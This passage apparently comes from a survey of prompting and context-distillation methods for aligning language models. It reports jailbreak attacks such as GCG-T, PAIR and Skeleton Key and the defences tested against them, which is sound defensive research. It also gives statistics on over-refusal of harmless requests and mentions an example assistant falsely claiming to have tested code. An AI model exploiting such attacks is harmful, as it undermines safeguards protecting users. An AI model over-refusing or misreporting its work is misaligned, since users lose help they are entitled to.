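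Evol-Instruct examples also produced worse results than SkillMix examples, both as prompt demonstrations and as fine-tuning data. On the test of checkable instructions, Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-2 on the 1,000 *LIMA* examples gave almost the same scores as URIAL's three demonstrations at every model size. At 70B, the scores were 31.0 and 31.1 per cent. Fine-tuning the 70B model on 56,000 examples written by GPT-4 raised its score to 43.5 per cent.

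Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each method moves a model's predictions away from those of the base model. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities p and q for the next token:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)]

The divergence between two sets of predictions is zero when their probabilities are identical. Over 25 SkillMix answers, URIAL changed Mistral's predictions substantially for the first few tokens, after which the divergence fell almost to zero. Fine-tuning on three examples produced a larger average divergence that never disappeared, and fine-tuning on 4,000 increased it further.

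So a prompt mostly affects how an answer begins, and the text already written then keeps the rest of the answer consistent. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that tuned and base models differ most near the start. It may also be a weakness, because the demonstrations might have little influence over the rest of a harmful answer once an attacker gets a prompted model to begin one. This remains untested, since the measurement covered only ordinary requests.

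A prompt makes every request more expensive, while fine-tuning costs more at the start but adds nothing to the cost of later requests. Context distillation removes the prompt's recurring cost by training the prompt's effect into the model's weights. Han points out that prompting lets one copy of a base model serve many purposes at once, because each request can include different demonstrations. Han also notes that developers can read the examples behind a bad answer.

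### Prompting a tuned model

Demonstrations that help a base model can make a tuned one perform worse. Zhao and colleagues tested the URIAL prompt on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a tuned model. With no prompt, it scored 7.92 on first questions and 7.18 on follow-ups. URIAL's rules alone made almost no difference, at 7.80 and 7.15, but the full prompt, which includes demonstrations, lowered the scores to 7.58 and 6.48. Adding larger numbers of SkillMix examples didn't help either.

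When the prompt contained URIAL's questions without their answers, the score for first questions fell to 4.29. The model sometimes tried to answer all of URIAL's questions along with the user's. A tuned model treats the questions in a prompt as requests, which a base model is less likely to do.

The loss from the full prompt is an alignment tax that a developer might accept in exchange for fewer harmful replies. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure whether the prompt reduces harmful replies, and they list safety among the kinds of alignment their experiments leave out.

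## Adding examples of safe answers

The HHH prompt contains no refusals of dangerous requests, but some other prompts consist almost entirely of difficult cases, each pairing an offensive or harmful message with a safe reply. Researchers have used these examples to make base models less toxic and to protect tuned models from jailbreaks, which are messages written to get round a model's safety training.

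### Retrieving similar conversations

Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023), in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, worked mainly with OPT, a family of base models from Meta. They took their demonstrations from ProsocialDialog, a public dataset that includes about 42,000 short training conversations in which someone makes an unsafe remark and gets a constructive reply.

For each new message, software picks up to ten of these conversations and puts them in the prompt, with the best match first. Every conversation opens with the same line about two people talking and labels the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". The user's conversation comes last, followed by the label for the model's turn.

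The researchers compared three ways of choosing the demonstrations. The simplest was to pick them at random. The second used BM25, a standard search formula that looks for shared words. The third used a "dense" retriever, which turns each conversation into a vector and finds the ones closest in meaning. If a user makes a sexist remark, the dense retriever should find good replies to other sexist remarks.

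The harder of their two tests of unsafe messages was DiaSafety, which contains about 1,000 messages likely to provoke an unsafe reply. None of them came from the collection that supplied the demonstrations. The results for OPT-6.7B, in per cent, were:

| Method | Safe, judged in context | Safe, judged alone | Fits the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 57.8 | 74.4 | 88.0 |
| Random demonstrations | 68.3 | – | – |
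| BM25 demonstrations | 71.2 | – | – |
| Dense demonstrations | 77.6 | 89.3 | 87.0 |
| Fine-tuning on safe replies | 74.2 | 94.5 | 73.5 |
| Director | 79.8 | 97.5 | 72.0 |

Ten dense demonstrations cut the share of replies that the main classifier labelled unsafe from 42.2 to 22.4 per cent. Random demonstrations achieved slightly more than half of this reduction. Telling the model to be helpful and harmless, without any demonstrations, cut the share only to 37.9 per cent.

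Demonstrations produced safer replies than fine-tuning according to the main classifier, which takes both the user's message and the reply as input. Fine-tuning did better on Perspective API, which scores the reply alone. Meade and colleagues suspect that Perspective wrongly flags replies that discuss the user's offensive remark in order to object to it. Director, which uses a trained classifier to steer the model away from toxic words as it generates text, scored best on both measures.

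Fine-tuning and Director produced replies that fitted the user's message less often than replies written with demonstrations. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, replies written with demonstrations won 69 per cent of their comparisons, against 42 per cent for the fine-tuned model's.

The method doesn't need a large collection, since toxicity still fell substantially when the researchers reduced the pool to ten conversations. Safe replies to unsafe remarks helped more than ordinary conversations, so the benefit doesn't come only from showing the model what a dialogue looks like.

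Shuffling the safe replies among the demonstrations did no harm, but shuffling all the lines did. Pairing questions with the wrong answers did far more damage on MT-Bench, probably because an objection to one racist remark often works for another, while answers to ordinary questions are rarely interchangeable. Meade and colleagues suggest that models may need only surface patterns to learn how to respond to unsafe messages.

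### What people thought of the replies

Human raters compared replies from the larger OPT-30B with and without ten dense demonstrations. They judged 150 messages from each of two collections, with three raters per message. "Prosocial" here means considerate and constructive. The figures are percentages of comparisons:

| Messages and quality | Preferred no demonstrations | Tie | Preferred demonstrations |
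|---|---|---|---|
| ProsocialDialog, prosocial | 8.7 | 20.2 | 71.1 |
| ProsocialDialog, engaging | 45.8 | 18.9 | 35.3 |
| ProsocialDialog, coherent | 14.2 | 31.8 | 54.0 |
| DiaSafety, prosocial | 14.4 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| DiaSafety, engaging | 26.7 | 19.1 | 54.2 |
| DiaSafety, coherent | 16.7 | 33.1 | 50.2 |

Raters preferred the responses generated with demonstrations in every case except engagement on ProsocialDialog messages. That exception conflicts with Meade and colleagues' conclusion that the demonstrations improved safety without making responses less engaging. Raters also agreed poorly about engagement, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.16 in that comparison, so neither engagement result is very reliable.

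Raters also preferred the prompted model to BlenderBot3-30B, which Meta built by training OPT-30B further on dialogue, including safe replies. On DiaSafety messages, they judged the prompted model more prosocial in 62 per cent of comparisons and BlenderBot3 more prosocial in 11 per cent.

Some of the published samples are still poor. In reply to a message about wanting to die, OPT-6.7B with ten demonstrations wrote that it had a family to support and felt like a burden. OPT-30B, also with ten, asked what was making the person feel that way. When a user insulted OPT-6.7B, it told the user to admit to not being very good at anything. The demonstrations had evidently led it to moralise, even when moralising was inappropriate.

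These experiments covered only toxicity, in conversations of at most two turns, so they don't show whether such demonstrations would stop a base model from politely explaining how to commit a crime.

### One or two refusals for a tuned model

A tuned model already refuses most plainly worded harmful requests, so its demonstrations have a narrower job, which is to make it refuse disguised ones too. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, proposed a simple method called In-Context Defense:

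1. The developer collects a few harmful requests.
2. A tuned model answers them without any disguise, and the developer keeps its refusals.
3. Software puts one or two of these pairs at the start of every conversation, as if they had already taken place.

The developer doesn't need access to the model's weights or even to its system prompt, the rules that come before a conversation with a tuned model.

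The researchers tested four tuned models on harmful requests from AdvBench, a public set of about 500, using automated attacks. In GCG-T, the attacker adds text optimised on other models. In PAIR, a second model keeps rewriting the request. The attacks succeeded in these percentages of cases:

| Model | GCG-T, no defence | GCG-T, two refusals | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
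| Vicuna-7B | 60 | 4 | 59 | 48 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 21 | 0 | 26 | 2 |
| Qwen-7B | 35 | 21 | 43 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 2 |

Adding one example refusal to the prompt reduced the GCG-T attack's success rate against Vicuna from 60 to 12 per cent. A safety reminder in the system prompt reduced it only to 39 per cent. But Vicuna remained vulnerable to another attack, PAIR, so even on one model the protection depends heavily on the attack.

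In a stricter test, the attacks were optimised against a model that already had the refusal demonstrations in its prompt. Two demonstrations lowered one attack's average success rate from 65 to 40 per cent and another's from 67 to 44 per cent. An attacker who knows about the demonstrations can still often succeed.

To explain why so few refusals might be enough, Wei and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of a harmful source of text, with weight λ, and a safe one:

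P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S

They assume that each refusal is more than e^Δ times as likely to come from the safe source. To bring the expected harm of a reply within ε of the safe source's, it is enough to have k refusals, where:

k ≥ (1/Δ) × [ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)]

With invented values of λ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and Δ = 2, two refusals are enough. If λ is 0.9, three are enough, because the number needed grows only logarithmically.

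This is the same kind of arithmetic as in the earlier example with careful and careless assistants. The proof assumes that both sources are equally likely to produce any given user message, so a provoking message doesn't change the odds. But jailbreaks are designed to change them, so a developer can't use the formula to calculate how many refusals are needed to withstand a particular attack.

Demonstrations can also work in the other direction, since harmful examples placed in a model's context can weaken its safety behaviour.

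In-Context Defense barely affected performance on ordinary tasks. With two example refusals in the prompt, GPT-4's MT-Bench score rose from 8.89 to 9.24, while Vicuna's fell from 6.68 to 6.59, a smaller drop than URIAL caused in a tuned Mistral. Short refusals may interfere less because they don't impose a format on ordinary answers.

### Choosing refusals to suit the request

Fixed examples of refusals may not help much against an attack unlike the ones they show. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested In-Context Defense, which uses such examples, against Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that Microsoft had described in 2024. The examples lowered the attack's average success rate over three tuned models from 53 to 41 per cent. Examples of refusing a different jailbreak lowered it to 43 per cent.

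Their alternative retrieves example refusals to match each user message. The collection starts with 50,000 undisguised harmful requests, each with a refusal. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer uses it to disguise a batch of harmful requests, has a robust model write safe replies, and adds the pairs to the collection. For every user message, a retrieval model finds the most similar stored requests, typically four, and the software inserts them into the prompt with their refusals.

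The examples must match the attack to be useful, so the researchers tested whether the software could retrieve the right ones. For two of the three jailbreaks, adding 8 to 16 examples was enough for nearly all retrieved examples to match the attack, even when the collection held 50,000 others. Accuracy was lower for the third, which translates requests into another language, because the collection already contained some multilingual requests.

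They tested the full method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all tuned. These are the average percentages of successful attacks:

| Attack | No defence | Fixed refusals | Retrieved refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG-T | 34.9 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 33.3 | 21.5 | 15.9 |
| TAP | 29.8 | 17.9 | 10.1 |
| Translation | 13.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| Renellm | 58.3 | 20.3 | 9.7 |

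For the last three attacks, the collection included 100 examples of the attack being tested, so those rows only show how well a developer can respond after discovering an attack. The first three rows are better evidence of how well the method protects against unseen attacks, because the collection held only undisguised requests.

Retrieval may not explain all of the improvement even there. The template also instructs the model to help safely and ethically, and repeats this just before the user's message. Chen and colleagues didn't report results for these instructions without the examples. Three of the researchers had also worked on In-Context Defense, so they presumably applied that baseline competently.

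Using more than two retrieved examples made little difference. Against Skeleton Key and Renellm, the average success rate was 18.5 per cent with two examples, 17.6 with three and 16.2 with four. Each model faced about 100 test prompts per attack, so differences this small could be due to chance.

### Role prompts and task prompts

Neither of these defences shows how demonstrations interact with the safety instructions that developers usually write. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, published in February 2026. They compared two short system prompts:

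- The role-oriented prompt (RoP) tells the model that it is a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, which should put safety first and refuse harmful requests politely.
- The task-oriented prompt (ToP) tells the model that its task is to give helpful, accurate and safe responses, and that it must refuse requests that could cause harm.

They added three demonstrations to each. One set contained ordinary exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, and the other refusals, such as declining to help someone hack into an account.

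The main test applied six kinds of jailbreak to the 520 requests in AdvBench, making 3,120 prompts. A safety classifier judged the replies. All five models in the comparison were tuned, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one of them, Qwen3-8B-Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers. These are the percentages of safe replies:

| Model | No prompt | RoP | RoP + ordinary | RoP + refusals | ToP | ToP + ordinary | ToP + refusals |
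|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Think | 52.0 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

Either system prompt on its own made every model safer. In the four models that don't write out their reasoning, adding examples to the role prompt usually improved safety further, by up to 4.5 percentage points, but adding them to the task prompt usually reduced it, by up to 21.2 points. In two cases, the task prompt with ordinary examples left a model less safe than with no prompt.

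Wang and colleagues report that demonstrations improve the role prompt by 2.0 to 2.2 points on average and worsen the task prompt by 6.6 to 8.7. The role averages leave out the reasoning model, while the task averages include it. The first figure also doesn't match their detailed results, which give 1.4. Treating both prompts alike produces these average changes, in percentage points:

| Demonstrations added | Four models without reasoning | All five models |
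|---|---|---|
| RoP + ordinary | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| RoP + refusals | +2.2 | −0.9 |
| ToP + ordinary | −7.0 | −6.6 |
| ToP + refusals | −6.9 | −8.7 |

The harm from adding examples to the task prompt is much clearer than the benefit of adding them to the role prompt. Across all four test collections and five models, adding ordinary examples to the role prompt lowered safety by 0.6 points on average, and adding refusals lowered it by 0.9. Without the reasoning model, ordinary examples raised safety by about 0.8 points, and three quarters of that gain came from Pangu.

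Adding examples doesn't always weaken the task prompt either. With that prompt, ordinary examples made Qwen3-8B safer on AdvBench, and adding examples raised its score on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, from 84.8 to 93.2 per cent. The study nevertheless describes the degradation on HarmBench as consistent.

### Why the two prompts might differ

Wang and colleagues explain the improvement as Bayesian inference, in which each safe reply is further evidence that the speaker is the character described in the role prompt. This could be why answers to harmless questions also helped.

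Their explanation for the task prompt is about attention, the process by which a model weighs earlier tokens when computing the next one. The weights add up to 1, so extra text leaves less for the instruction. If the instruction has length L₀ and the demonstrations have total length L_F, they argue that the instruction's expected share falls roughly in proportion to:

L₀ / (L₀ + L_F)

They add that models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long context. But both system prompts come at the start of the context and are about the same length, so adding the same demonstrations should weaken both equally. The role prompt also includes an instruction to refuse. Something other than length must explain the difference, and the argument doesn't establish what.

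The researchers also attribute the greater harm from refusals to their length. But the printed refusal example is shorter than the ordinary one (22 words versus 25). In the four models without reasoning, refusals also did no more damage on average than ordinary examples. The researchers acknowledge that their explanations are hypotheses and that they didn't examine the models' attention directly.

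They suggest that each step of the reasoning model's reasoning gives an attack another chance to succeed. Demonstrations made this model less safe with both prompts, so developers should be especially careful about adding them to reasoning models. The comparison included only one such model, though, so the result may not hold for all of them.

Chen and colleagues' template combines a task prompt with refusals, which this study advises against, yet it protected all three of their models. This could be because their examples resembled the attack, or because the template repeats the safety instruction after the examples. If text in the middle of a prompt weakens an instruction, stating the instruction at both ends is an obvious remedy, but neither study tested this separately.

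The 2026 study tried only one wording of each prompt and always used three examples. It also didn't test examples without a system prompt, which is the setup In-Context Defense uses. So its results don't contradict the earlier finding that one or two refusals can help, but they do show that a developer can't assume that adding safe examples to existing instructions will make a model safer.

### Refusing harmless requests

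A model given several example refusals may start refusing too much. *OR-Bench* (2024) uses the common definition of over-refusal, which is failing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible answer is possible. One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

None of the defences described above was properly tested on harmless questions that sound dangerous. Wei and colleagues argue that In-Context Defense avoids rejecting harmless prompts, but their evidence comes from general benchmarks, which contain few such questions. Chen and colleagues tested code, maths and factual questions. A model could do well on all of these and still refuse to help the shopkeeper.

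Retrieved refusals can lead the model to refuse harmless requests. One of the jailbreaks hides a harmful request inside an ordinary editing task, so the matching demonstrations show the assistant refusing to improve a table. Someone who only wants help with a table could get four of these refusals in their prompt. Whether the model would then refuse depends on how well it identifies what the stored requests have in common besides the table.

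The 2026 study of system prompts used XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe and 200 unsafe ones. But the study reported a single refusal rate for each model under attack, without separating safe prompts from unsafe ones or comparing results with and without demonstrations. Its figures therefore can't show whether the demonstrations caused over-refusal.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares defences more broadly and finds that those based on in-context examples usually balance safety and usability better than rule-based checks or very cautious methods in which a model examines its own output. Over-refusal varied greatly between models and was consistently worse on XSTest than on ordinary requests from Open Assistant.

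The size of the problem is clearer for safety instructions in general. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a safety prompt raised the share of unsafe XSTest prompts that a model refused from 59.0 to 78.5 per cent (39 more prompts). It also raised the share of safe prompts wrongly refused from 13.2 to 24.0 per cent (27 more prompts).

Real users might send far more borderline harmless requests than harmful ones. If they sent ten borderline requests for every harmful one, a prompt with these effects would cause about five or six unnecessary refusals for each additional correct refusal. A developer could accept that for an application where harmful answers are very dangerous, but it would be a bad tradeoff for a general assistant.

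Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, found a similar trade-off with rules text alone. They added a brief reminder not to answer questions that violate regulations:

| Model | Safe replies, no reminder | Safe replies, reminder | Over-refusal, no reminder | Over-refusal, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.7% | 77.9% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
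| Qwen3-8B | 68.9% | 84.2% | 5.1% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.8% | 88.7% | 5.9% | 14.4% |

On the hardest set of harmless requests, the reminder raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate from 15 to 41 per cent. It improved safety slightly more in larger models, but their over-refusal rose at least as much, so the trade-off remained.

These figures don't apply directly to demonstrations, because an example refusal shows the model a specific kind of request to decline, which could make it more selective than a general warning does. But some loss of helpfulness still seems likely, since URIAL on Llama-2-7b was safer and slightly less helpful with eight examples than with three.

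It is sensible to include examples of harmless requests that sound dangerous, with helpful answers. URIAL includes one, the detective question, whereas In-Context Defense and the retrieval method demonstrate only refusals. A mix of both would give the model evidence about which requests to refuse, though none of these studies measured how much it would reduce over-refusal.

### Longer prompts and retrieval time

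Adding two fixed refusals to the prompt slows responses very little. In-Context Defense increased Vicuna's average response time by 2 per cent and GPT-4's by less than 1 per cent. Software can also store the processed examples for reuse, as with URIAL.

Retrieval takes more time and memory. In Chen and colleagues' timing test on factual questions, retrieving and adding four examples increased the total time by two thirds, from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. Finding the examples accounted for 13.3 seconds of the increase, and processing the longer prompt accounted for the other 19.2. Memory use nearly doubled, from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes, because the retrieval model was almost as large as the model being prompted.

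A smaller retrieval model would use less memory, and BM25 doesn't need a neural network. With OPT-6.7B, BM25 gave about two thirds of the dense retriever's safety gain, which could be a reasonable compromise on limited hardware. However, BM25 looks for shared words, so it might do worse when an attacker rephrases or translates a request.

Meade and colleagues point out that many messages don't need safety demonstrations, and suggest that future systems could retrieve them only when needed. That would spare most users the delay and the risk of unnecessary refusals. But any harmful message the system failed to flag would reach the model without the extra protection.

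## Training the prompt's effect into the model

The HHH prompt takes up part of the context window in every conversation. In Askell and colleagues' models, it filled roughly four fifths of the 8,192-token window, leaving about 1,500 tokens. Adding a few examples of refusals would soon have left no room for the user's messages.

The prompt also uses computation and memory. The model has to process about 6,700 tokens before it can answer a one-line question. Storing the processed prompt avoids repeating this work, but the stored results take up memory, and the model uses them again for every token it writes.

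Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation to get the effect of the prompt without its length. Fine-tuning on the prompt's text would also free the space it takes up in the context window, but it makes a model more likely to write conversations like those in the prompt, such as one about pasta, rather than respond as if it were continuing from them.

### Matching the prompted model's predictions

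Context distillation uses two copies of a model. The teacher has the prompt and its weights stay fixed. The student has no prompt, and training changes its weights. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a piece of ordinary text, X.
2. Put the prompt C in front of X and record the probabilities the teacher gives to the next token at each position in X.
3. Run X through the student without the prompt.
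4. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The quantity to reduce is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions:

L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the student. Suppose that only three tokens are possible at some position, with these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Teacher, with prompt | Student, without prompt | Contribution to the loss |
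|---|---|---|---|
| "Could" | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.392 |
| "Just" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.139 |
| "Why" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.069 |

The loss at this position is about 0.18 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Training raises the student's score for "Could" and lowers the other two, each in proportion to the gap between the columns. If the student's probabilities move to 0.6, 0.26 and 0.14, the loss falls to about 0.02.

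This calculation doesn't use the token that comes next in X. If X continues with "Why", ordinary fine-tuning makes "Why" more probable, whereas distillation still makes "Could" more probable because the teacher gives it a higher probability. The student therefore doesn't learn to imitate X, which only supplies positions at which to compare the two models. This is why text that wasn't written for an assistant can still transfer an assistant's behaviour.

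### The recipe

Anthropic used the method again in its next large project. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes it more fully. Half of the text came from the models' pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The researchers presented each Stack Exchange question as a human's message and a top-rated answer as the assistant's reply, which kept this half close to the conversations the model would have later.

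The 52B base model processed each text with the HHH prompt in front of it, and the 50 highest log-probabilities at every position were stored. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and a dataset of 350 million tokens, storing every probability would have required about 23 trillion numbers. Storing only the top 50 log-probabilities and their tokens requires 35 billion. A 51st category holds the combined probability of all the other tokens, so the student model learns their total probability but not how to divide it among them.

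Models of all sizes then trained on these stored predictions. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, started at a twentieth of the pretraining rate and fell to zero. Distillation used 350 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 400 billion used in pretraining, so it took little compute by comparison.

In the formula, teacher and student start as the same model, but in this recipe the 52B model was the teacher for every model size, so only the 52B student learned from a prompted version of itself. A distilled 3B model learned from a much larger model as well as from the prompt, and comparing it with the prompted 3B model can't separate the two influences.

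### How close the copy comes

In the toxicity tests, the distilled and prompted models scored similarly at every size after non-toxic openings, and from about 13 billion parameters upwards after toxic ones. Both kinds of model received the same explicit request for a non-toxic completion, which may have made their scores more alike than their behaviour is in general. Both lost a little accuracy on Lambada.

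Askell and colleagues write that contractors in live conversations chose the prompted model over the distilled one about 53 per cent of the time, a lead of about 21 Elo points. Their table of results gives 54 per cent, or 28 points, at both 13B and 52B. They call this slight preference weak evidence that distillation lost something.

The loss from distillation is small, but so was the prompt's measured benefit in that experiment. In comparisons against models given the full prompt of fourteen example conversations, the distilled models did about as well as models given only one. However, the distilled models kept to the dialogue format without any example in their context.

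Distillation worked better than fine-tuning on the prompt's text in the comparisons of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers put two short conversations before the questions. As in the counting example, fine-tuning on the prompt apparently taught the model the pattern, but the model still needed a cue to start following it.

### Can a copy do better than the original?

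Context distillation does not reward the student for improving on the teacher, because the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly. If the HHH prompt makes a model express doubt about its recall of election results but not about its explanations of physics, a perfectly distilled copy will do the same. Askell and colleagues also worried that prompts in general may only get a model to imitate some blend of its training text, and so never to exceed the performance shown in that text.

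Context distillation can be useful even if it works no better than the prompt, because it frees context space that the developer can fill with a second prompt. Askell and colleagues suggest repeating the process, distilling one context after another, and compare this to loading a model with a long-term memory. In principle, this would let a developer use more text than the context window can hold. They didn't test it, and small losses could build up over many rounds.

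A small student model can also do better than the same model with a prompt, because it learns from a larger teacher. A developer can also train the distilled model further on a signal that does reward improvement.

### The start of training on human feedback

Bai and colleagues took this last approach. At the start of their project, the distilled 52B model was their only assistant, so crowdworkers compared its replies. The first dataset contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from red teaming. They trained a preference model on this dataset and used that model to choose the best of several replies from the distilled model, which gave crowdworkers better replies to compare in the next round.

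The prompt also shaped the weights. The distilled models were the starting point for reinforcement learning, with this reward:

r_total = r_PM − λ D_KL(policy ‖ policy₀)

The policy is the model in training, policy₀ is the version it started from, and r_PM is the preference model's score. The last term penalises the model for moving away from the distilled assistant. With λ at 0.001, the penalty hardly mattered. A divergence of 100 nats, more than the models typically reached, would lower the reward by only 0.1. That is about the difference in score between two replies when people prefer one of them 52.5 per cent of the time.

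Few-shot prompting supplied most of the practice requests too. The researchers put about ten good human messages in a large model's context and had it write more. This produced 369,000 new requests, which they added to 137,000 from the crowdworkers' conversations. Training was about equally efficient with either kind of request.

Some of the prompt's gaps probably carried over into the data. Early versions of the trained assistant gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed mild displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to their red-teaming procedure, in which workers always chose the worse reply, so the data showed what to avoid but hardly ever how to respond thoughtfully to a harmful request. They wanted the assistant to explain why such a request was harmful and try to talk the user out of it, which they nicknamed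 "hostage negotiation". The HHH prompt would not have helped, since it gave the distilled model no such response to imitate. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

### How far the training went beyond the prompt

Bai and colleagues graphed crowdworkers' preferences relative to the distilled 52B model. Workers clearly preferred the final assistant, which the researchers had retrained about once a week on new comparisons. Models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful replies than models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, which were still very helpful. The preference model predicted a larger gain than people reported, partly because the test conversations differed from those in training.

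In one experiment, the researchers had the distilled model write up to 64 replies to each message and showed workers the one that the preference model scored highest. They estimate, very roughly, that their final models were about as good as this or better. If so, the distilled model could already produce a reply close to the final models' standard about once in 64 attempts, and much of the effect of reinforcement learning was to make such replies typical.

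Prompting still did better than training on two tests. On the programming test HumanEval, a base model trained on code scored slightly higher with a version of the HHH prompt containing a couple of coding examples than after reinforcement learning from human feedback. That prompt again included the assistant's false claim to have tested the function. On TruthfulQA, a plain model given 50 example questions beat the trained assistant given none. Training improved the score a bit less than half as much as the examples did. Bai and colleagues had hoped that a truly helpful model wouldn't need examples, but they write that theirs was very far from this.

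In each of its three most confident mistakes on Anthropic's test, the preference model rated a polished but subtly wrong reply above one that admitted ignorance. The HHH prompt teaches a model to admit doubt, so further training against this preference model could remove that habit.

### Fine-tuning on a prompted model's answers

A developer can also have the prompted model write complete answers and fine-tune the student on them. This gives the student less information than distillation, because each position has a single target token instead of a full set of probabilities. But the developer can discard or rewrite bad answers before training, so the student can become better than the model that wrote them.

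Sun and colleagues (2023) used a method of this kind, called Self-Align, in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. They wrote sixteen general principles and five demonstrations in which an assistant works out which principles apply to a request, then answers or declines. They used this text to prompt LLaMA-65b, a base model, to answer a large set of requests, most of them written by a model. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on its own answers, with the principles and demonstrations removed. Finally, they used context distillation to make its replies longer and more detailed. The process needed fewer than 300 lines of human writing, whereas Bai and colleagues had collected tens of thousands of human judgements.

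*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, has a model revise its answers before they are used as training data. A model trained to be helpful answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and writes a revision. Few-shot examples show it the format of critiques and revisions, which it sometimes confused without them. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions. The few-shot examples show how to correct a draft rather than how to talk to a user, so the training data can contain better answers than the model gave at first.

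Both methods depend on the model's own judgement. If it doesn't recognise an answer as harmful, neither a list of principles nor a critique will remove that answer from the training data.

### Learning from the student's own text

The 2021 method compares the teacher and student on text that neither model generated. In use, the student has to continue its own text. If it starts a reply in a way the prompted teacher never would, it then has to continue a kind of text that its training hardly covered.

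In February 2026, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, proposed a way round this. The student answers a request without the prompt. The teacher, which has the prompt, then gives its own probabilities at each position of the student's answer, and training brings the student closer to them. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model being trained. For a request x, a prompt c and a student's answer y, the loss is:

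L(θ) = E[(1/|y|) Σₜ D_KL(p_θ(·|x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ p_teacher(·|c, x, y₍<ₜ₎))]

The sum runs over the positions in the answer, |y| is its length, and y₍<ₜ₎ is the part written so far.

The student and teacher have also swapped places in the divergence. Suppose a reply to a dangerous request can only start by refusing or complying, and the teacher complies 0.1 per cent of the time and the student 10 per cent. With these invented numbers, the 2021 formula gives a loss of 0.10 nats and the reversed one gives 0.37. The reversed version heavily penalises a student for being likely to write things the teacher almost never would, which seems the right emphasis for safety. However, it puts less weight on whether the student reproduces everything the teacher might say.

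Ye and colleagues distilled a system prompt for safety into three tuned models. The task was to judge whether a statement violated safety standards, and to explain why, using 500 test items from collections of hateful and offensive language. The percentages of correct judgements were:

| Model | No prompt | With prompt | Earlier distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
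| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

All six distilled models beat the prompted version of the same model, five of them by about 4 points or more. So a distilled model can outperform the prompted model it imitates, at least on tasks where answers can be scored as right or wrong. The results were similar with a prompt for medical questions.

This doesn't contradict the mathematics, because accuracy and the loss measure different things. If a teacher labels a hateful post correctly with a probability of 0.7, a student that raises this to 0.9 matches the teacher less well but is right more often. The student also trained on thousands of answers to the same kind of question, while the prompted model had only the prompt. Ye and colleagues give a similar explanation for their experiments on maths and games, where the student had additional training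 problems.

The smallest Llama gained the most, but it began at 30.7 per cent, well below what guessing should give on a yes-or-no judgement. It probably often failed to give a usable verdict, and both the prompt and the training corrected that. The on-policy method's advantage over the earlier one is less certain, because it ranges from −0.2 to 2.4 points and each score, based on 500 items, has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The earlier method in this comparison also trained on answers written by the teacher, whereas Anthropic's original recipe used a mix of web text and Stack Exchange.

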